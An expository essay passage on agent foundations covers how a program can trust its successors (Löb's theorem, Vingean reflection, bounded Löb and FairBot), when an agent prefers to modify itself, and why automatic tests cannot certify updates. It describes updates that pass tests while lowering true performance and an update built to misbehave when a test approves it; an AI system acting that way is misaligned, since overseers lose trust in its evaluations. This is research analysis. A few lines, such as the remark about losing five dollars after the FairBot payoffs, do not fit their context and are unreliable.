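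James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) reduces the problem of successors to a program that has to answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program and every later program in any chain of successors should accept the chocolate. An obvious design is to accept a successor only after proving that it is "good", meaning that it and all its possible successors will take the chocolate. But a program with this design can't prove that it is good itself, because it would have to prove that any successor it can prove good really is good. For a successor that refuses chocolate, this means proving that it will never prove that successor good, which Löb's theorem rules out.

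Payor's solution, which others had suggested years earlier, is to redefine a good program as one that takes the chocolate and for which there is a proof that each successor it accepts is good in this same sense. To approve a copy of itself, the program then has to show only that if it has proved a successor good, a proof exists, which is trivially true. It doesn't have to guarantee in advance that all future proofs are correct.

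We still have to believe that the proofs are correct before we can conclude that every successor will take the chocolate. The solution is also fragile, as Payor acknowledges. The program would reject a successor that searches for a proof that a safety proof exists, rather than for the safety proof itself, even though that successor seems just as trustworthy.

An agent can't work out exactly what its future versions will do, so it has to judge them by how they reason. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this problem "Vingean reflection" in work that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe that the search was directed at winning and was effective. Similarly, a passenger can trust a friend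 to drive to the airport by an unfamiliar route, though unlike the agent, the passenger doesn't have to prove anything.

### Trust without proof

Probabilistic reasoning offers a way around the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for it, and a logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities. But an agent that trusts its later probabilities may still be unwilling to let its later self act on them.

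In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't choose to modify the other given the chance. An agent therefore trusts its later self if it wouldn't choose to reprogram it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The robot can serve as an example. Tonight it could solder a connection that forces it to recharge at noon. The argument compares this with leaving its circuits alone:

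1. Soldering the connection is worth the same as only pretending to solder it and then choosing to recharge at noon. This assumes that the world rewards the robot for what it does and not for how it decides.
2. That combination is worth no more than the best combination of an action tonight and an action at noon.
3. The robot expects its noon self to play its part in the best combination, without knowing what that part is.
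4. So the robot can do at least as well by choosing the best action tonight and leaving the noon decision alone.

The third step needs the strongest assumptions. One is that the robot's separate choices don't interfere with each other. In an example from *Understanding Trust*, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability *r*, it expects 5*r* dollars from red and 10(1 − *r*) from green. It will choose red if *r* is above two-thirds, and it would then have a reason to reprogram itself.

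The third step also requires the robot to value the unknown noon action at least as highly as if it already knew which action was best. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it, and admit that the requirement almost defeats the purpose of reasoning about an unpredictable successor. Their theorem also applies only if each modification changes only one later decision.

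*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript from 2026, weakens the assumption about the value of unknown actions and shows that errors in the agent's estimates add up rather than multiply. If the robot's errors are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, it will value reprogramming itself at most 0.04 more than staying as it is. With enough practice, the average error shrinks to zero. To guarantee this, the manuscript must either assume something about how the agent's decisions are related or require the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, though ever more rarely. Such repeated trials are impossible for a robot that will make a decision only once.

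The manuscript covers only later versions of the agent that share its system of probabilities. For a successor that forms its own probabilities, it suggests building on Demski's *Communication & Trust* (2025). The earlier agent might pass on its standards for good reasoning instead of a forecast of what the successor will do.

### Proofs of limited length

A robot with limited memory can't search through all possible proofs, so it might seem safe from Löb's theorem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that it isn't. Write □<sub>*n*</sub>P for "P has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a claim about a number *k*. If *f*(*k*) grows fast enough, then

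$$\vdash\forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\rightarrow p(k)\big)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\vdash\forall k>\hat{k},\;p(k),$$

where ⊢ means "the system proves" and *k̂* is some fixed number. In words, if the system can prove for every *k* that a short enough proof of *p*(*k*) would make it true, then it can prove *p*(*k*) for every large *k*. For realistic proof systems, "fast enough" probably means only faster than the number of digits in *k*, so the limits on proof length can be quite tight.

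Critch applies this to two copies of FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. If both cooperate they get 2 points each, and if both defect they get 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let *p*(*k*) be "two FairBots that search proofs of up to *k* characters will cooperate". A proof of *p*(*k*) within the limit would make them cooperate, so by the bounded theorem they cooperate when *k* is large enough. You would expect both searches to run out and both copies to defect, because each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument. The proof that makes itself true gains each player a point over mutual defection, whereas the first agent loses five dollars by such a proof.

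*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the bounded theorem stronger support. Critch's version assumed that a system can confirm a proof of a given length using a number of characters proportional to that length. The newer paper proves that a polynomial number is enough.

A bounded robot can have some trust in its own proofs. For any fixed length, it could list every string of that length, check which are valid proofs, and confirm that none proves a particular false claim. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10<sup>34</sup> strings of 20 characters, and useful proofs are much longer. Critch's theorem is an obstacle to finding one argument that covers every length.

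### Testing updates instead of proving them safe

Engineers usually test an update before approving it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement to a program and reject everything else. Their proof constructs an update that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. The argument is the same as for the box with the red and green lights, with approval in place of prediction. A test that uses random numbers and is wrong at most a third of the time is also impossible.

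Moser and colleagues recover some guarantees by limiting both the number of proposed updates and how long each one runs. A test can then simulate them all and reliably pick one that improves the score within the time limit. But that score may not be the one that matters. Suppose the robot tests each update for an hour, and every update adds one delivery in that hour but wears out the motors, so the robot makes two fewer deliveries later in the day. After five updates, it makes five more deliveries in the tested hour but five fewer over the whole day. Moser and colleagues construct a similar chain, in which every update raises the measured score but lowers the true one.

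Amin is more hopeful about proofs in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. Requiring a proof for every modification makes it possible to prove properties of a whole system that can rewrite itself. This doesn't contradict Moser and colleagues, because such a system may reject good updates that lack proofs. That may be an acceptable trade-off for a robot that works around people.

### What a physical self-model adds

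The five-and-ten problem, Troll Bridge and the Löbian obstacle can affect any agent that reasons logically about its own code and acts on the results, even if it knows no physics. If the robot deleted its circuit diagram and kept its program, it would still be exposed to all three. An agent that learns only from rewards avoids the proofs behind these problems, though it may never discover that some of its options are good.

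A reductionist self-model adds physical explanations for actions that the agent doesn't expect to take. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that the robot's circuits are damaged, and that a damaged robot goes right half the time. If a working robot never goes right, then going right is certain proof of damage. If a working robot goes right once in a thousand trips as an experiment, the probability of damage given that it goes right is only about

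$$\frac{0.5\times10^{-9}}{0.5\times10^{-9}+10^{-3}}\approx5\times10^{-7},$$

or one in two million. The robot can then judge the right-hand corridor on its merits.

But the same self-model can make it harder to explore unpredictably. Most programs produce "random" numbers with a fixed formula, and a robot that knows the formula and its current state can work out when it will next explore. It would do better to use electrical noise, which it can't predict in practice even with a complete theory of physics.

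Another specifically physical danger, from Christiano's argument about despair, is that an agent may accept that physical law determines its output without recognising that output as its own choice. The agent in the five-and-ten problem knows exactly which program it is, so it doesn't make this mistake, but it still takes the five dollars.

As with logical induction, the reassuring results cover the robot's program but not its hardware. Demski and colleagues deliberately leave the hardware out because, they argue, it doesn't matter as long as it runs the software faithfully. The robot can't assume its hardware will do that near the boiler room.
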